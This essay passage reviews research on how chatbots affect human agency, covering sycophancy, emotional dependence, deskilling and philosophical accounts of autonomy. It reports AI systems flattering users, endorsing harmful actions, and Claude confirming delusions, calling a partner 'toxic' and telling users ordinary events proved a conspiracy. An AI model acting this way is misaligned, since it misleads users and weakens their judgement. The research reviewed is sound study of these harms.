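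A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's chats. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| What might be distorted | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
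|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to weaken people's agency in some way, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some conversations, Claude told people that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them.

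The mild rates are weak evidence of lost agency, because the mild level includes asking "should I send this now?", which people ask their friends every day. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "mild" rating and a "moderate" rating as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users who seemed to have adopted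 false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to weaken the user's agency became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

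Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated" but actively ask for verdicts and scripts, so the findings are awkward for anyone who relies on consent or a ban on manipulation to protect users. But each log covers only one conversation, so the logs can't show whether the man and his sister made up, or whether he could still write to her himself. Someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think they have underestimated the number of people harmed. The logs also don't show what users would have done without Claude. Some might have asked a friend who took their side just as readily.

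### Models that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

Researchers tested models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where forum users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. These models are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of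 Claude.

The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. After eight rounds, those with the supportive model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the critical model, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, and the effects were larger. Neither telling people that the advice came from an AI nor making it sound less friendly significantly changed its effect on their judgement.

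Participants trusted the supportive model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They had asked for a second opinion, and many described the model as objective or fair, although it was only agreeing with them.

It is less clear that participants' judgement got worse. In the imagined disputes, other people had decided that the participant's character was in the wrong. But nobody knew who was to blame for the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also compared support with criticism, so the difference could have come partly from the critical model making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

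Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, created a neutral comparison by adding a second step that removed approving language from the model's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The study measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, so it isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that flattery has less effect than a comparison with criticism implies.

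In their three-week main study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering model than with the neutral one. People who used the flattering model were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

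The flattering and neutral models did not differ significantly on several other measures, including how much time people spent with others, how well understood they felt by them, and how humble they were about their own opinions. The man with the chatbot may therefore begin to find his sister more effort to be with, but still see her as often, at least within three weeks.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who lets users choose how they are helped will give them more control, but many will use it to choose flattery.

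### Emotional dependence

Several trials have tested whether regular conversations with AI make people emotionally dependent on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early one, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The later version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions.

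People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off, but this correlation doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, since all of them had one.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked some of their 183 participants to talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day for three weeks, and the others to play word games as a control. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, although a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

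The best evidence that dependence can develop comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed how much a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. Its replies ranged from warm, with claims of feelings and experiences, to cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday.

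The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging at first, on a 100-point scale, but only four points more by the last session. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending. Over the month, this sadness averaged about six points higher with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. People who had used the friendly versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

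Psychologists distinguish liking an activity from wanting to continue it, because people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more and like it less over the month. Some of them probably fit this pattern by chance, because ratings drift from week to week. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. It implies one additional person showing this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendly version instead of politics with a cold one.

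Most of these people were not clinically addicted. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, and it is normal to miss a daily conversation that is about to end. Still, moderate friendliness produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that level than to either extreme. This attachment formed without the pressure tactics that some companion apps use.

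### Skill and persistence

The man in the example might also lose the ability to write a difficult letter. The closest evidence comes from medicine and education, where researchers can test how people perform after the AI is taken away.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software pointing growths out. But the study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the fall.

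Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam where no one could use AI. They did not notice that they had learned less. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided stating the answer. They did even better in practice, and scored about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI. This supports the design view, because both versions used the same model and only the one that gave away answers did measurable harm.

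Adults can lose out in the same way. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Among those with AI, people who had asked it to explain things tended to do better. In experiments by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 people, about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as maths and reading made people do worse and give up more often once the help stopped.

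These experiments show that people who get answers from AI often learn less and that some stop trying sooner, but not how long these effects last. People find it frustrating to spend ten minutes without a tool they have just got used to, and they might be as persistent as before by the next day. The Polish study covers months of real work, but it is the only one of the four that did not assign people at random.

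### The case for delegation

Not every lost skill reduces a person's agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but still gets where she wants to go with GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers her only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. They also accept that deferring to someone can be harmless. Gerald Dworkin went further and allowed that a person who wants to do whatever her priest tells her may still be autonomous. Someone who lets a chatbot plan her meals defers much less, so she should be able to count as autonomous too.

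Disabled activists made a similar argument long before chatbots. The independent living movement understands independence as having control over the help one receives, not as doing everything unaided. By that standard, a blind man becomes more independent when an AI reads his post to him, because he no longer has to wait for a neighbour and let the neighbour see his bank statement. Someone who finds writing hard because of dyslexia or a stroke may be able to deal with her landlord herself if a chatbot drafts her letters.

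People who can't afford expert help have a similar reason to delegate. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease has an option she would otherwise lack, even if a lawyer would explain it better. Roughly a quarter of the Claude users who relied on it most seemed to have no other working source of support. Their lack of support is worrying, but it is also a reason to let them keep using the chatbot.

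Delegation can also free people for work they care about more. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed this. If AI writes feedback on students' work, a teacher can spend the time saved helping students use the feedback. The participants concluded that automating a task, even without human oversight, could sometimes give people more agency than supervising the machine would. They offered this as a possibility and had no data on what teachers do with the time.

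Earlier tools caused similar alarm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken people's memories. Teachers worried that calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their basic skills, except with sustained use at around age nine or ten, when children are still learning those skills.

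The comparison with calculators and GPS is reassuring about skills, but less so about judgement. A calculator gives the same answer whatever the user hopes for, while the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often told people what they wanted to hear. People who use GPS still choose their destination, but the man with the chatbot may be letting it decide how angry to be with his sister, which would give it much more control over his life than doing his arithmetic would.

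### Telling chosen delegation from loss of agency

The man's habit passes Frankfurt's test if he approves of it on reflection. People who delegate for good reasons can pass this test, but so can people who have lost agency. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs. The Turkish students would probably have endorsed their way of studying until they saw their exam results.

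Christman's question about how a person came to have a desire works better. If the man has always hated writing letters and would still delegate them after learning how the chatbot had affected him, the habit is his own. If he began because he was busy, and then lost confidence in his own words because he never used them, he might reject the way the habit formed once he understood it.

His history still doesn't show whether he could stop. Raz's conditions on abilities and options cover that, since the man might no longer be able to write to his sister, or might have nobody else to ask for advice. Relational accounts also cover what has happened to the relationship itself. Christman's and Raz's accounts together come closest to separating the two cases, and neither requires people to do everything for themselves.

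A study that applied them would have to ask participants, before they started using the tool, what they want to remain able to do alone. A student might want to understand statistics but not care if she forgets how to format references. The researchers would then randomly give some participants the tool for several months and leave the others with their usual help, if any, such as friends or a search engine.

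Afterwards the researchers would need to test participants, without the tool, on the abilities they had wanted to keep. They would also need to find out whether participants had tried and failed to cut down, and whether they still had someone else to turn to. Tracking liking and wanting separately, as Kirk and colleagues did, would help identify people who keep using the tool without getting much out of it. Finally, participants would see a record of their use, learn what the developers had trained the system to do, and say whether they wanted to keep using it as before.

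None of the existing studies does all of this. Bastani and colleagues tested what students could do alone but not how attached they were to the chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues measured attachment but not whether people could manage their problems without the AI. The ideal study would also need an exception for disabled participants. Testing how a blind man copes without his reading tool would show only that he is blind, so researchers should ask him whether he decides when to use it, what it reads and who else sees his letters.
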